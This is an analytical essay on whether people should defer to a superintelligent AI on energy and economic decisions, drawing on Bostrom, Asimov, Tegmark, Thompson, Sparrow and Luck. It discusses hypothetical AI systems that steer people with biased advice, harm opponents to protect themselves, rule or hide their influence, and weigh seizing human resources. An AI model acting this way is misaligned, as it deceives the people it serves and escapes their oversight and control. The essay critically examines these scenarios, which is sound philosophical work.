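# Should People Defer to a Superintelligent AI on Economic and Energy Decisions?

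## What deferring to a superintelligence means, and the argument for it

A superintelligence is a hypothetical AI system that greatly exceeds the best human performance in virtually all intellectual domains. In *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2003) included scientific creativity, general wisdom and social skills among those domains. He excluded Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, because it was good at only one thing. He also excluded corporations and the scientific community, which can do things no individual can, because he thought they were too loosely integrated to count as a single intellect. No existing system meets the definition. The question is whether, if one did, the people who run economies and energy systems should follow its guidance when they cannot see for themselves that it is right.

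Suppose a country has to close its coal plants within fifteen years, and its energy ministry must decide where to build their replacements. The ministry's engineers favour gas plants close to the big cities. A superintelligence recommends nuclear stations on a thinly populated coast, with new transmission lines running inland, and predicts cheaper electricity and fewer blackouts over forty years. It will explain its reasoning to anyone who asks, but that reasoning depends on thousands of interacting estimates of demand, weather and fuel prices, and nobody in the ministry can check more than a fraction of them.

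The recommendation is advice if the ministry remains free, in law and in practice, to build elsewhere. A ministry that has dismissed its own planners, or whose lenders refuse to fund any site the system opposes, is free in law but can hardly use that freedom. Deference is following another's judgement because it is theirs, without being convinced by the reasons for it. A minister who builds on the coast because the system recommended it is deferring, whereas one who works through the estimates and comes to agree is not. Binding authority is the standing to make decisions that others must carry out. Deference and binding authority can each exist without the other, since a ministry may defer for years to a system that has no authority over it, and officials may obey a binding order that they think foolish.

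Reliance on the system comes in four degrees. The ministry may consult it, treating its recommendation as evidence alongside the engineers' studies. It may follow the system by default, building on the coast unless someone produces a reason not to. Parliament may pass a law that binds the ministry to the system's choice, so that officials have to buy the land and sign the contracts whatever they think of the site. Or the system may carry out its own decision, placing orders and directing contractors without waiting for an official to act. The binding law removes the ministry's right to refuse, but the plan still needs the cooperation of officials, who could withhold it in an emergency. Once the system acts for itself, that last check is gone too, and anyone who objects has to stop work already under way.

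### The argument in four steps

Applied to the power stations, the case for deferring runs as follows.

1. Where to build is a question of knowledge: the best site depends on facts, and on predictions about cost, demand and risk.
2. The superintelligence knows more about these matters than any person or institution.
3. It seeks the good of the people it serves.
4. Those people will therefore do better by following its guidance than by following their own judgement.

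Bostrom came close to this in 2003, when he wrote that a superintelligence would be better than humans at working out which policies lead to which results, and that people could delegate many investigations and decisions to it. The best-known statement is his principle of epistemic deference (deference on matters of knowledge and belief), from chapter 13 of his book *Superintelligence* (2014). In the paraphrase on the EA Forum, a discussion site of the effective altruism movement, a superintelligence's beliefs are more likely to be true than those of humans, so humanity should defer to its opinion "whenever feasible". Bostrom himself claims only that the machine's beliefs are probably better on most topics. He introduced the principle while discussing which goals to give such a machine, assuming that its makers could already load any goal they liked. The principle therefore bases deference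 on the system's superior knowledge and gives no reason to believe that the system seeks anyone's good.

According to the track-record argument, a ministry that weighs the system's recommendation against its own engineers' view will tend to be less accurate than one that simply defers. Lange (2025), in *Epistemic Deference to AI*, takes this argument from the philosophers Joseph Raz and Linda Zagzebski. Suppose that, of two sites, the system picks the better one 95% of the time and the engineers 70%, and that their mistakes are independent. They will disagree in 32% of cases, and the system will be right in about 89% of those. Overruling the system therefore improves accuracy only if the engineers can identify beforehand the few disagreements in which they are right.

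Lange thinks that people sometimes can. He argues that an opaque system with a good record comes to look infallible, and its users assume that it has already taken account of whatever they know. His rule is to defer by default but hold back on any of four grounds: the question lies outside the domain in which the system has proved reliable, there is evidence of bias or recurring error, a comparably reliable human or AI authority disagrees, or the user has reasons that the system plausibly did not consider. So the ministry would hesitate if the system had repeatedly underestimated construction costs, or if a local geologist brought unpublished borehole records.

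That rule is workable for the second degree of reliance, and Lange devised it for today's specialised systems, few of which he thinks would qualify even for deference by default. It transfers badly to a superintelligence, because its safeguards would be weakest for the system people would be most tempted to defer to. The comparably reliable authority would have to be another superintelligence, and a ministry could seldom judge that the system had overlooked something.

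### Where the objections fall

The first premise, that the decision depends on knowledge, looks weakest when a choice benefits some people and burdens others. Stations on the coast would put the risk on a few villages and send most of the electricity to the cities. Better predictions do not settle how much the country should pay to spare the villages. Bostrom's partial answer is that, insofar as ethics is a matter of reasoning and evidence, a superintelligence could do that better too, and people unsure how to value an outcome could ask it to estimate what they would have thought after very long reflection. This preserves the premise by broadening what counts as knowledge, but it also risks value lock-in, where one set of values governs the future and can no longer be revised.

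The draft chapter *What Good is Superintelligent AI?* contains an objection to the second premise, even though a superintelligence may seem to know more by definition. The objection is that intelligence has many dimensions, so greater overall intelligence may not help with a particular problem. A maximally capable system might also need so much computing power and time that its answer to climate change would come too late. The point about delay is speculative, and the chapter's examples of what AI systems cannot do come from work that newer systems have made partly out of date. But it is fair to ask for specifics, so the ministry needs evidence that the system knows more about this coast and this grid, including whatever people there know but have never written down.

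Whether the system seeks people's good is a question of alignment, the match between what an AI system pursues and what the people it serves want or need. Great intelligence does not guarantee alignment. Bostrom's well-known example is a superintelligence whose only goal is to manufacture paperclips. He also worried about machines that serve only their creators, and about a false utopia in which people find too late that they have lost something essential. A system that gave slightly too much weight to cheap electricity might choose the coast for reasons no villager would accept, and its recommendation would look just as competent as an aligned system's. Bostrom argued that a superintelligence with a friendly goal would keep it, because changing the goal would make it less likely to be achieved. By the same reasoning, a superintelligence would also keep a goal that its designers had got slightly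 wrong.

Someone could grant all three premises and still resist the conclusion. The political philosopher Lippert-Rasmussen, writing about rule by human experts, points out that the available options may depend on who decides. Villagers who take part in the decision might offer land, or accept a wind farm that they partly own, on terms they would refuse if the plan were imposed on them. A second-rate choice from that wider set of options could be better than the expert's best choice from the narrower one. A superintelligence would presumably foresee this and recommend public hearings. That answers the objection if the system only advises, but it does so less fully if the system decides, because the villagers' cooperation depended on the decision being partly theirs.

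Even if people would do better by following a system, it doesn't follow that they owe it obedience. The four steps concern only the system's skill at making decisions, not its legitimacy, which is the right to make binding decisions for others. Philosophers disagree about what confers that right, and some hold that even a kind machine ruler would dominate its subjects, because it could interfere in their choices and they could not control it. An argument for the third or fourth degree of reliance therefore needs a further premise about who may rule, and the system's record and good intentions are not enough on their own to establish it.

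### What a mistake may cost

Suppose the ministry accepts the argument in general but allows that, in this instance, the system may be mistaken or misaligned. A short calculation gives the largest chance of failure at which following it still pays. Let G be the gain from following the system, measured against what the ministry would have chosen for itself. With probability p the recommendation goes wrong and causes a loss L instead. The average result is (1 − p)G − pL, which is positive only when

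p < G / (G + L).

Suppose the gain G from cheaper electricity is €10 billion, and the loss L from a contaminated coast and a failing grid is €1,000 billion. The limit on the chance of error is then 10/1,010, or about 1%, so a ministry that was 98% sure of the system should still decline. If the ministry instead builds a single station first and keeps the old plants in reserve, it can reverse the decision. Suppose this reduces L to €20 billion. The limit then rises to 10/30, or about 33%. Keeping a decision reversible usually costs something, but even if the reserve plants cost a fifth of the gain, G drops to €8 billion and the limit is still about 29%.

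Enthusiasts will reply that G should be far larger than 10. *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI* (Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn, 2020) describes a scenario in which superintelligence speeds up innovation in energy and many other fields, and economic growth rates rise, plausibly by several orders of magnitude. The paper assumes this scenario to examine what would follow, and does not argue that it is likely. With L at 1,000, G would have to reach 500 to raise the tolerable probability to a third. But Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn also think it plausible that the risk of destruction, up to human extinction, would not be very small. Gains on that scale therefore come with comparably large possible losses, and if G stays fixed while L grows without bound, the tolerable probability shrinks towards zero.

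The formula doesn't show how to estimate p. If the ministry asks the system, it is relying on the judgement in question, and a good record on small reversible decisions may not carry over to large ones. The formula also doesn't account for a long series of decisions. A 0.5% chance of disaster passes the test above, but over a hundred independent decisions the chance of at least one disaster is about 39%, which matters a great deal if recovery from the first is impossible. A single flaw in the system's goals would also make the failures happen together. The cities collect G while the villages could bear L, but averaging gives the same result as if one person were gambling with her own money. The formula also leaves out what people lose by no longer deciding for themselves, even when every decision turns out well.

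The ministry's own choice might also end in disaster. A calculation that assumes human judgement is safe, and so leaves the harm avoided by deferring out of G, sets the limit too low and can understate the case for the machine.

### How well present systems forecast

Most economic guidance rests on forecasts, and AI systems became much better at forecasting during 2026. In February, the forecasting platform Metaculus (2026) still ranked its professional forecasters above AI models but projected that the models would overtake them by mid-2027. By July, several AI systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters, people with exceptional forecasting records, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*. On 5 September, an AI won the seasonal Metaculus Cup for the first time, and other AIs came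 second and fifth, according to the Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*. Governments have begun to buy such forecasts. For example, the startup Mantic has worked for the British government, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Startups are betting on AI to predict the future*.

These results need some qualification. The institute last collected superforecasters' predictions in 2024 and extrapolates from them. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* stresses this weakness, though Good Judgment sells human forecasting and so has an interest in the matter. *The copier line* (Dominus, 2026) examined the ForecastBench questions drawn from prediction markets, for which forecasters receive the current market price. By 11 August, 442 forecasters had scored worse than that price, and none, human or machine, had clearly beaten it.

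For the ministry, the kind of question matters more than the ranking. Most tournament questions are about what will happen, such as whether electricity prices will rise next year. The ministry wants to know how prices will change if it builds power stations on the coast, which is a conditional forecast, and whether the stations would cause the change, which is a causal one. Governments tend to build where demand is already growing, so high prices after construction may have little to do with the stations. Around late 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute found that AI systems did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones. Experts interviewed for Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, published in late 2026, believed that the systems had improved but still trailed the top superforecasters. To test causal forecasts, the institute's researchers are using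 the strategy game Freeciv, in which they can reload a saved game, change one decision and see what follows. Nobody can rerun a national grid this way, and long-range forecasts are even harder to check because a power station runs for decades and researchers score most forecasts within months.

The evidence supports consulting these systems, and perhaps following them by default on the kinds of questions that forecasting tournaments score. A superintelligence would greatly exceed the best humans in virtually every domain, so a system that only matches them at forecasting falls well short. Such a system could predict next year's electricity prices as well as any human team and still give worse advice than the ministry's engineers about building a reactor on that coast.

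## Benevolent machine rulers in Asimov and Tegmark

Nobody can observe a society that follows a superintelligence, so writers have imagined one. Their stories work as thought experiments in which the writer assumes the machine is wise and kind, and the reader can ask whether anything is still wrong. The stories are not evidence of how such a machine would behave, because the writer decides what happens.

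Asimov's *I, Robot* (1950) ends with "The Evitable Conflict", a story in which four computers called the Machines direct the world economy, one for each region. The First Law of Robotics forbids them to harm a human being or, through inaction, let one come to harm. Under their guidance, unemployment, famine and war have disappeared. People follow the Machines, in effect by default, because they believe it is the wisest course, not because any law or police force makes them. Nobody can check the Machines' workings, because engineers used each electronic brain to design a more complicated one, ten times over.

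### The errors, one by one

Stephen Byerley, the World Co-ordinator, is worried about some small failures that ought to be impossible. World Steel, for example, has produced 20,000 long tons too much. Byerley gives the Machine its original data, its own answer and the later figures, and asks what went wrong. It replies, "The matter admits of no explanation."

At Tientsin, a plant that grows yeast for food has shut several vats and laid off a few thousand workers. The region's vice-co-ordinator points out that waste is still below 0.1% of output and that the yeast industry has grown twentyfold. In the Machine's first years, however, waste was nearer 0.001%. He also mentions Rama Vrasayana, whose iodine plant failed after a more efficient competitor opened in the same city. The Machine had allowed the new plant and never warned Vrasayana to modernise or merge.

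The Mexican Canal is two months late, partly because of a cave-in. The engineer in charge, Francisco Villafranca, had used figures that ignored the effect of heavy rain on the walls of the cut. When his superiors ran his data through the Machine again, its answer did not match his figures. He protested that the Machine had given him a different answer the first time and that he had followed it faithfully. His superiors believed the new answer and offered him a junior post, and he resigned.

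Finally, the mercury mines at Almaden in Spain are producing too little. Europe's vice-co-ordinator suspects that the owner, Consolidated Cinnabar, never consulted the Machine. The company is now selling the mines to local buyers, and she expects them to follow the Machine more closely.

Byerley learns that Vrasayana, Villafranca, five directors of World Steel and at least one of the men behind Consolidated Cinnabar belong to the Society for Humanity, a group of powerful industrialists who oppose the Machines. He concludes that they are ignoring good instructions to discredit the Machines, and he plans to ban the Society. Susan Calvin, an expert on robot psychology, disagrees and argues that the Machines caused the errors deliberately, to remove their opponents from positions of influence while doing them as little harm as possible. Economic disruption harms humanity, and destroying the Machines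 would cause the worst disruption of all, so the Machines protect themselves first.

Calvin admits that she is guessing, and the evidence is weaker than she or Byerley notices. The Society recruits factory heads and company directors, so members would turn up in many large business failures whatever the cause. Byerley never counts the members whose firms are thriving. Calvin doesn't account for the workers at Tientsin, and nothing in the story suggests they opposed anyone. A broken Machine that couldn't explain its mistakes would look much like a scheming Machine that refused to explain them. The energy ministry choosing sites for its power stations would have the same difficulty telling a fault from a scheme if a recommendation turned out badly.

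### How advice becomes control

Byerley assumes that people can at least disobey. Calvin replies that the Machines use each act of disobedience as data for the next problem. Once a Machine has data on how far an executive tends to depart from its instructions, it can bias the next instruction so that his departure produces the intended result.

Suppose the ministry distrusts its adviser and always builds 80% of the capacity it recommends. An adviser aiming for 8 gigawatts will then recommend 10. More generally, if people carry out a fraction k of every recommendation, an adviser aiming for a result x recommends x/k. The ministers believe they have used their own judgement, and in law they have, but they still build the 8 gigawatts the adviser wanted. The recommendation is no longer advice, because rejecting it changes nothing. It is also no longer honest, because it will mislead anyone who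 treats "10 gigawatts" as the adviser's estimate of what the country needs, including a ministry that only wanted a second opinion.

Adjusting instructions to allow for disobedience would not by itself cause a steel surplus or a collapsed canal, because the Machines would still be aiming for the best economic result. They must also have chosen results that damage particular people. Villafranca says he followed the Machine's answer, which was wrong. Vrasayana disobeyed no instruction, because he never received the warning he needed. So the Machines' opponents could not protect themselves by obeying or by disobeying.

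Villafranca's superiors relied on the Machine to judge its own conduct. A copy of its first answer, stored where the Machine couldn't alter it, would have settled his complaint. The ministry could also have its engineers estimate demand before they see the system's figure, and ask about any large gap. But records can't reveal a warning that the system never gave, and a superintelligence might predict the engineers' estimate and stay close enough to it to avoid questions.

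This kind of steering also doesn't require a superintelligence. Asimov's characters describe the Machines as specialised calculators that cannot grade cotton, because expert buyers judge it by touch and can't say what they are feeling for. To steer people, an adviser needs a good model of how they respond to its advice and influence over enough of their decisions. A system could have both and still be much worse than the best humans at other things.

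### Calvin's defence

When Byerley protests that humanity has lost its say in its own future, Calvin answers that it never had one. People were always at the mercy of climate, war and economic forces they did not understand, she says, but the Machines now understand those forces. The Machines may even know that humanity would be happier in a farming society or a rigid caste system. If so, they will take humanity there, preferably without telling anyone, because people would resist.

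The defence has some force as a comparison of results. If people can control neither famines nor the Machine, they eat better under the Machine. People also tend to overestimate the control they would be giving up. Even an energy ministry that considers itself independent still depends on foreign gas prices and the weather.

But people who can't control their circumstances may still control how they respond to them. In a drought, townspeople can decide whether to dig wells, ration water or move away. Unlike a drought, the Machines anticipate people's responses and work around them. Calvin warns Byerley that if he tries to ban the Society, he will be blocked at every turn. Handing control to such an agent therefore takes away the control over their own response that people keep in bad weather.

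Calvin's claim that people never had any say is also doubtful within the story. The inhabitants of the Tropic Region have wiped out the tsetse fly and the malaria mosquito and have watered deserts. They gained some control over their circumstances by learning how those circumstances worked. Even if the Machines helped, people could understand and use that help. If the Machines now understand economic forces, they could extend human control by explaining them. Calvin's defence is a reason to want the Machines' knowledge, but not a reason for secrecy. She justifies the secrecy separately, arguing that the truth would make people unhappy and hurt their pride. But if people would object so strongly, that is surely a reason to ask them first.

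The defence would also excuse a general who seized power, since he too could say that his subjects had always depended on the harvest and on world prices. But his subjects can ask him for his reasons, and he can change his mind, so they can reasonably demand more of him than of a harvest. At best, Calvin shows that people might be better off under the Machines, which leaves open whether even kind rule of this sort is domination.

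### Tegmark's rulers

In *Life 3.0*, the physicist Max Tegmark (2017) varied these assumptions one at a time. He sketched twelve possible futures, four of which directly concern who should rule.

| Scenario | Who decides | What people receive | What they lose | Whether they know |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benevolent dictator | The AI, though people choose among ways of life that it has designed | Leisure, and freedom from poverty, disease and nearly all crime | Privacy, and any say in the basic rules | Yes |
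| Protector god | The AI on the largest matters, through hidden interventions; people on most others | Protection from disasters, and a feeling of control | Better technology, and any help that would expose the AI | Many doubt that the AI exists |
| Zookeeper | The AI | Survival, for some | Control over their lives | Yes, and they lament it |
| Enslaved god | The people who confine the AI | As much wealth and technology as the controllers share | Inventions too risky to use | The controllers do; others may not |

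The benevolent dictator divides the Earth into sectors, including one for learning, one for parties, one for wildlife and several for different religions. Some rules apply everywhere, such as the bans on harming others and on building a rival superintelligence. Others are local, and people who break them can usually choose between the punishment and permanent banishment from the sector. Everyone wears a device that lets the AI watch, sedate or kill them. The AI supplies every basic need and limits how many children people may have.

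Most people in this world approve of the arrangement, but Tegmark adds that those who want more freedom keep quiet because challenging the AI would be suicidal. Widespread approval is therefore poor evidence that the arrangement is good. An outsider could not tell whether people were contented or frightened, and the AI could tell but would have no need to act on it. Even contented people may come to feel that their lives are pointless, since the AI has already solved any problem they might work on.

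In the much bleaker zookeeper scenario, as *AI Aftermath Scenarios* (Conn, 2017) summarizes it, an all-powerful AI keeps some humans around, and they feel like zoo animals. Yet Tegmark also describes the benevolent dictator's Earth as a zoo, one so well furnished that people enjoy living in it. People have no more power under the dictator than under the zookeeper; the two worlds differ in how well the AI treats them. If the dictator's goals shifted a little, its subjects could end up in the zookeeper's world with no means of objecting.

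The protector god comes closest to Asimov's Machines, but it conceals its existence as well as its influence. It might prevent an accidental nuclear war in a way that people dismiss as luck, or plant the idea for an invention in someone's sleep. To stay hidden, it must allow some suffering that it could prevent. Tegmark compares it to the British codebreakers of the Second World War, who let some German attacks go ahead to avoid revealing that they could read the enemy's messages. The AI can't hand over its technology either. If it had designed a cheap, clean power station, it would have to wait until human engineers could plausibly invent one from its hints. In the meantime, people would go on breathing coal smoke and feeling in control of their energy policy.

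In the enslaved god scenario, people keep real control but give up some of the benefit of consulting a superintelligence. They confine it and, to be safe, use only those of its inventions that they can understand and build themselves. The energy ministry would have to turn down the plan for nuclear stations on the coast, because its staff can check only a fraction of the estimates behind it.

It also matters who controls the machine. A small group could use it to abolish poverty or to rule everyone else, and even if the group's intentions were good at first, its successors' might be worse. Tegmark notes that most organisations fall apart within years or decades. If the AI is conscious, confining it could amount to slavery, though he allows that designers might build one with no feelings. These problems don't make the enslaved god worse than the dictator, because people can at least try to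 remove bad human controllers, who will eventually die.

### What the public was asked

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on risks from AI, ran a public survey to accompany the book. Respondents said who should be in control if superintelligence arrives and which of the twelve futures they preferred. *Superintelligence survey* (Tegmark, 2017) reports the answers of the first 14,866 participants.

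With a random sample of that size, sampling error would be less than one percentage point. But these respondents chose to take part, many presumably because they were already interested in AI or in the book, and a larger sample of the same kind would not correct that. The short description of the benevolent dictator that the institute offered alongside the survey also invites a favourable answer, because it says that most people in that world view the AI's rule as a good thing. The description of the zookeeper says that its humans lament their fate.

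A 2025 national survey of 2,000 American adults is a better guide to public opinion. The Future of Life Institute's *Americans want regulation or prohibition of superhuman AI* reports that 64% opposed developing superhuman AI until it is proven safe. The institute campaigns for restrictions on AI, so its choice of questions deserves some scrutiny. The question was also about building such a system, so the result doesn't show how many people would accept its rule once it was proven safe.

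### What keeps the ruler kind

Asimov relies on a built-in law, and his story shows how such a law can fail without anyone breaking or rewriting it. The First Law protects each human being. Calvin says that because the Machines work for everyone at once, they apply it to humanity as a whole and may harm a few people slightly to spare many. Vrasayana therefore loses the law's protection. Calvin believes the Machines keep such harm to a minimum, but the Machines themselves judge how much harm is necessary.

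Tegmark's dictator is kind because its makers gave it a good goal. They had the foresight to give it a subtle definition of human flourishing rather than tell it simply to maximise reported happiness, which it might have achieved by putting everyone on a morphine drip. The scenario assumes that the makers got this right, but the argument for deference needs to establish that alignment. Any mistake would also be permanent, since the AI forbids a rival and nobody dares to oppose it.

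Self-interest might restrain a ruler that has no goodwill at all. Thompson (2025), in *Some economics of artificial super intelligence*, modelled a superintelligence that cares nothing for people and wants the zinc they own, perhaps to make paperclips. Suppose it is too strong to punish and people have nowhere to flee. If it seizes everything, it gains S now but only s in each later year, because people who have lost everything produce little. If it takes a moderate share, like a tax, it gains T every year, where S is greater than T and T is greater than s. Let δ, a number between 0 and 1, be the value it puts on a tonne of zinc next year relative to a tonne today. Taxing pays at least as well as seizing when

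δ(S − s) ≥ S − T.

If seizing everything yields 100 immediately (S) and 5 in each later period (s), while taxing yields 30 every period (T), the system will tax as long as its discount factor (δ) is at least 0.74. At a δ of 0.9, taxing forever is worth 300 and seizing everything is worth 145. Thompson expects a superintelligence to be patient because it has no natural lifespan, and so to behave like a rational autocrat who wants productive subjects.

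People also avoid the worst outcome in other settings of the model. If they can flee to rival superintelligences, each one has a reason to take less. If a system has only one chance to take anything, people can refuse to produce more than they need to live on, and a patient enough system will then pay in advance for more. Thompson concludes that the worst outcome happens only when the system is short-sighted, people cannot escape it, and there is no credible punishment.

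This kind of restraint is far from benevolent. Thompson accepts that the same logic covers enslavement, in which the system would give people food, education and medical care only as far as that raised their output. The result also depends on people remaining useful. Suppose the system could seize everything and then use the land and electricity to run mines that yield 40 a year. At a δ of 0.9, seizing would be worth 460, against 300 for taxing, and the advantage would be larger for a more patient system. Thompson anticipates this objection and argues that a superintelligence would have better uses for its computing power than mining zinc, and would leave that work to people. That explains what people would do if the system kept them, but it doesn't show that their output would be worth more to it than the land and electricity they use. He also suggests that people could pay a self-sufficient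 system to stop harming them, but it is hard to see what they could offer a system that needs nothing from them.

In the model's first setting, by contrast, people can still punish theft with less harm to themselves than the theft causes, and the system buys its zinc at the market price. Thompson's list of punishments includes limiting the system's computing power and electricity. A ministry that let a superintelligence run the national grid would give up one of the few threats that could make the superintelligence deal fairly.

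## Whether people ruled by a kind machine are free: Sparrow and Luck

In 1970, *Life* magazine quoted Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, as saying that once computers gained control, people would survive only as long as the machines allowed it, and that with luck the machines "might decide to keep us as pets". In 2015 Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak welcomed the idea, because he thought people would want to be the family pet and be taken care of all the time. A well-kept dog gets regular meals and veterinary care and has no bills to pay, so we can ask what people would have to complain about if a superintelligence treated them at least as well.

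In *Friendly AI will still be our master*, the philosopher Robert Sparrow (2023) argues that people ruled by a kind machine would have lost their freedom. In *Freedom, AI and God*, Morgan Luck (2024) replies that the loss might be worth accepting.

### Freedom as non-domination

On the everyday view, which Isaiah Berlin called negative liberty, people are free as long as nobody stops them from doing what they want. Philosophers in the republican tradition object that this view counts people as free even when they can do as they like only because someone more powerful lets them. Philip Pettit, a leading republican, gives the example of a rider who lets a horse go wherever it likes. The horse is not free, because the rider can pull on the reins at any moment.

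Under Pettit's 1997 definition, one party dominates another to the extent that it has the capacity to interfere, on an arbitrary basis, in certain choices that the other can make. Because the capacity is enough, one party can dominate another without ever interfering. Because the definition concerns certain choices, domination can cover only part of a life and comes in degrees. For example, an employer may dominate his staff at work but have no power over how they vote.

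Pettit calls interference arbitrary when nothing forces the person who interferes to respect the interests of those affected, as they themselves judge those interests. Interference can be arbitrary in this sense without being random or badly reasoned. In later work he calls it uncontrolled, meaning that the people affected have no control over it. Someone who overrides your choices to serve her own idea of your good therefore dominates you, even if her idea is better than yours.

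On this account, as *Digital Domination* (2025) explains, the absence of interference is neither enough for freedom nor required for it. A slave is unfree even if the master never interferes, and a taxpayer whose government interferes every month may be free, provided citizens can effectively contest what the government does. *Moral Attitudes of Sentient ASI towards Humanity and Implications for AGI Development* (2026), which lists a benevolent dictator among the possible outcomes of superintelligence, points out that any form of government limits individual freedom. A republican would agree that governments set limits, then ask whether the people living within those limits control them.

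Pettit also offers a rough check, the eyeball test. Free citizens can look one another in the eye without the fear or flattery that another's power might prompt. A tenant fails the test if she laughs at her landlord's jokes because he could evict her.

### Sparrow's argument

Sparrow's case against even a friendly superintelligence runs as follows.

1. People are free only if nothing has arbitrary power over their choices.
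2. Power is arbitrary unless the people subject to it can contest its use and, in the last resort, remove whoever holds it.
3. A superintelligence could override people's choices, and could outwit any attempt to restrain or remove it.
4. A superintelligence would therefore dominate people, however well it behaved.

Sparrow concludes that anyone who cares about freedom has a strong reason to halt research that might produce such a machine. His argument does not depend on the machine's motives, so making it kinder would not make people free. On his view, the subjects of Tegmark's benevolent dictator would be unfree even if they were all happy.

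Sparrow's argument depends most on its third step, which he takes from writers such as Bostrom and does not defend. These writers fear an unfriendly superintelligence because it could defeat human controls. It is fair to use the step against them, since they cannot ignore that power when they imagine a friendly machine. But Sparrow gives no reason to accept his conclusion to someone who thinks people could keep a superintelligence under control.

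*Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* (2026) shows why that person's task is hard. Republicans usually respond to domination by reforming the institution responsible, either narrowing its mandate or replacing its officials. An independent central bank is tolerable partly because legislators can change its mandate, and occasionally do. But if the domination comes from the gap in ability itself, reforming the institution cannot remove it.

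Sparrow considers the reply that a friendly AI would consult people first, and might serve as a kind of executive that carried out what they wanted instead of deciding what was good for them. He accepts that AI can often be used this way. But republicans want power to be "hostage to reason", which for Sparrow means that a government must justify itself in terms citizens accept, and that something must stop it when they are not convinced. An AI that listened carefully would meet only the first requirement. If a superintelligence that ran the power grid held a referendum before closing any plant, and had respected the result fifty times, voters would still have no way to make it respect the next one.

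Another reply is that designers could build the machine so that it never wanted to harm anyone. Sparrow admits that this case pushes republican intuitions to their limits. But he argues that people would still be subject to the machine's will, because it could harm them if it wanted to. They would be free only if it could not act against their interests, presumably because its design made it unable to want to. He doubts that such a machine would count as an agent, or that anyone could impose such a limit on a superintelligence. Fixing its motives would also risk value lock-in.

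A critic could object that the test "it could if it wanted to" is too strict. The army could overthrow the government in most democracies if enough soldiers wanted to, yet few Danes would say that their army dominates them. A republican can answer that an officer planning a coup has to win over other officers, risks prison and may face a general strike, and that these obstacles work even against people who badly want power. The superintelligence Sparrow describes would face nothing comparable. His answer to the second reply therefore depends entirely on whether the third step of his argument succeeds.

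Removing all of the machine's independence recreates the problem with Tegmark's enslaved god, whose controllers could rule everyone else. *Misalignment or misuse?* (2025) adds that full alignment would not help, because the system would pursue its controllers' goals, even thoughtless or malicious ones. *A Virtuous AI is an Existential Risk* (2026) describes a similar dilemma for designers: a very capable AI with a genuinely virtuous character could endanger humanity, while one built to be subordinate would be easier to push into unsafe behaviour.

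Sparrow finally applies the eyeball test. He argues that people could not meet a superintelligence as equals, so they would pander to it as dogs and cats do to their owners, and worrying about its reaction would make it hard for them to plan. The test adds less than he suggests. A patient can look a much cleverer surgeon in the eye because the surgeon needs the patient's consent, so what matters is unequal power, which the earlier steps already cover. The test also assumes that people know they have a ruler. Many subjects of Tegmark's protector god would pass it because they doubt that they have one.

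### Luck's parallel with God

Luck uses an example to explain why the friendly case matters so much. Most people will board a plane even though it might crash, because the best outcome is a safe arrival. If the best outcome were a hijacking that everyone survived after a few traumatic days, they would refuse without asking about the odds. Likewise, if the best superintelligence can offer is life as a pet, and that life is bad, nobody needs to estimate the other risks.

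Luck restates Sparrow's argument so that it applies to anything sufficiently powerful. We should want to be free, and so should not want anything to dominate us. A friendly superintelligence would dominate us, so we should not want it to exist. Luck then substitutes God for the machine. He assumes only that God has at least as much power, knowledge and goodness as the machine, and could intervene in the world even if he never does. The same premises imply that we should not want God to exist. Anyone who hopes there is a God, whether or not they believe in one, must reject a premise or find a relevant difference between God and the machine.

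Luck looks in Sparrow's own reasons for a difference between God and a kind machine. God's goodness does not make him different, because Sparrow says that a ruler who interferes only for people's benefit still dominates them. God might consider people's wishes before sending a flood, but they could not remove him if he ignored those wishes. God also does worse on the eyeball test, because people would find it even harder to face him as an equal than to face a machine.

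Sparrow also doubted that something unable to form certain desires could be an agent. Luck replies that most people can't want to torture a child for fun, yet they are still agents. A perfectly good God could not want anything immoral either. If such a God is still an agent, a machine that can't want to harm people might be one too. This removes one of Sparrow's objections to the safeguard he said freedom would need, but it doesn't show that engineers could build that safeguard.

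That gap points to a difference Luck's comparison leaves out. The God he has in mind is good by definition, whereas engineers could be wrong that their machine is good. People also choose whether to build a machine but not whether God exists, so someone could hope for a God and still think it reckless to build an imitation. Paolo Benanti, who advises the Vatican on AI, argues in *How the Catholic Church thinks about superintelligence* that there is a moral imperative to ensure that AI never becomes humanity's master. Luck would presumably ask him why one master is welcome and the other is not, and either difference would give him an answer. A strict republican could instead accept Luck's conclusion and hope that there is no God.

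### Luck's case for less than complete freedom

Luck's own solution is to give up the premise that we should want unqualified freedom. He imagines two futures that begin the same way. Humanity uses a friendly superintelligence to transform itself, sinks into decadence and decides to attack any alien civilisation that might threaten its comforts. In one future, the machine cannot act against human interests, and humanity destroys or dominates all other sentient life. In the other, the machine can act against human interests, and it stops the attack. Luck thinks the second future is clearly better, even though the machine dominates people only in that one. He concludes that we should want what he calls optimal freedom, which is as much freedom as possible while leaving room for a dominator that interferes only when that is right.

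He does not think preventing a wrong always justifies interference. Stopping a parent from burning a child with a cigarette is worth the loss of freedom, but stopping one from scolding a child slightly too harshly is not. He also cites the philosopher Anca Gheaus, who argues that parents should keep some power to dominate their children because eliminating it would damage the care and intimacy that children need. She still wants the arrangement that dominates children least.

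The two futures do show that a self-governing people can endanger others. Ordinary governments restrain violent citizens without dominating them, because citizens as a body control the government. This solution fails in Luck's story because all of humanity is at fault. Energy policy can raise the same problem. A country that insists on burning coal harms its neighbours and people not yet born, none of whom can vote there, and a superintelligence able to overrule its energy ministry could protect them.

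But the example supports a check on humanity more clearly than it supports a master. A treaty body answerable to the neighbouring countries could restrain the coal-burning one while remaining open to challenge. In the alien case, a superintelligence might refuse to help with the attack, which would be enough if people could not manage it alone. Luck's argument needs a situation in which every milder remedy fails. Such situations may exist, but a ruler with the power to deal with them would also hold that power the rest of the time, and only the ruler would be in a position to judge when it was needed.

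In *There is no “AI” in “Freedom” or in “God”*, a reply to Luck, Koutsakis and Giannakaki (2024) call his approach highly problematic if people understand how the superintelligence works, and even more so if they don't. The energy ministry would be in the worse of these positions because it can check only a fraction of the system's reasoning and would have to trust that each interference was right.

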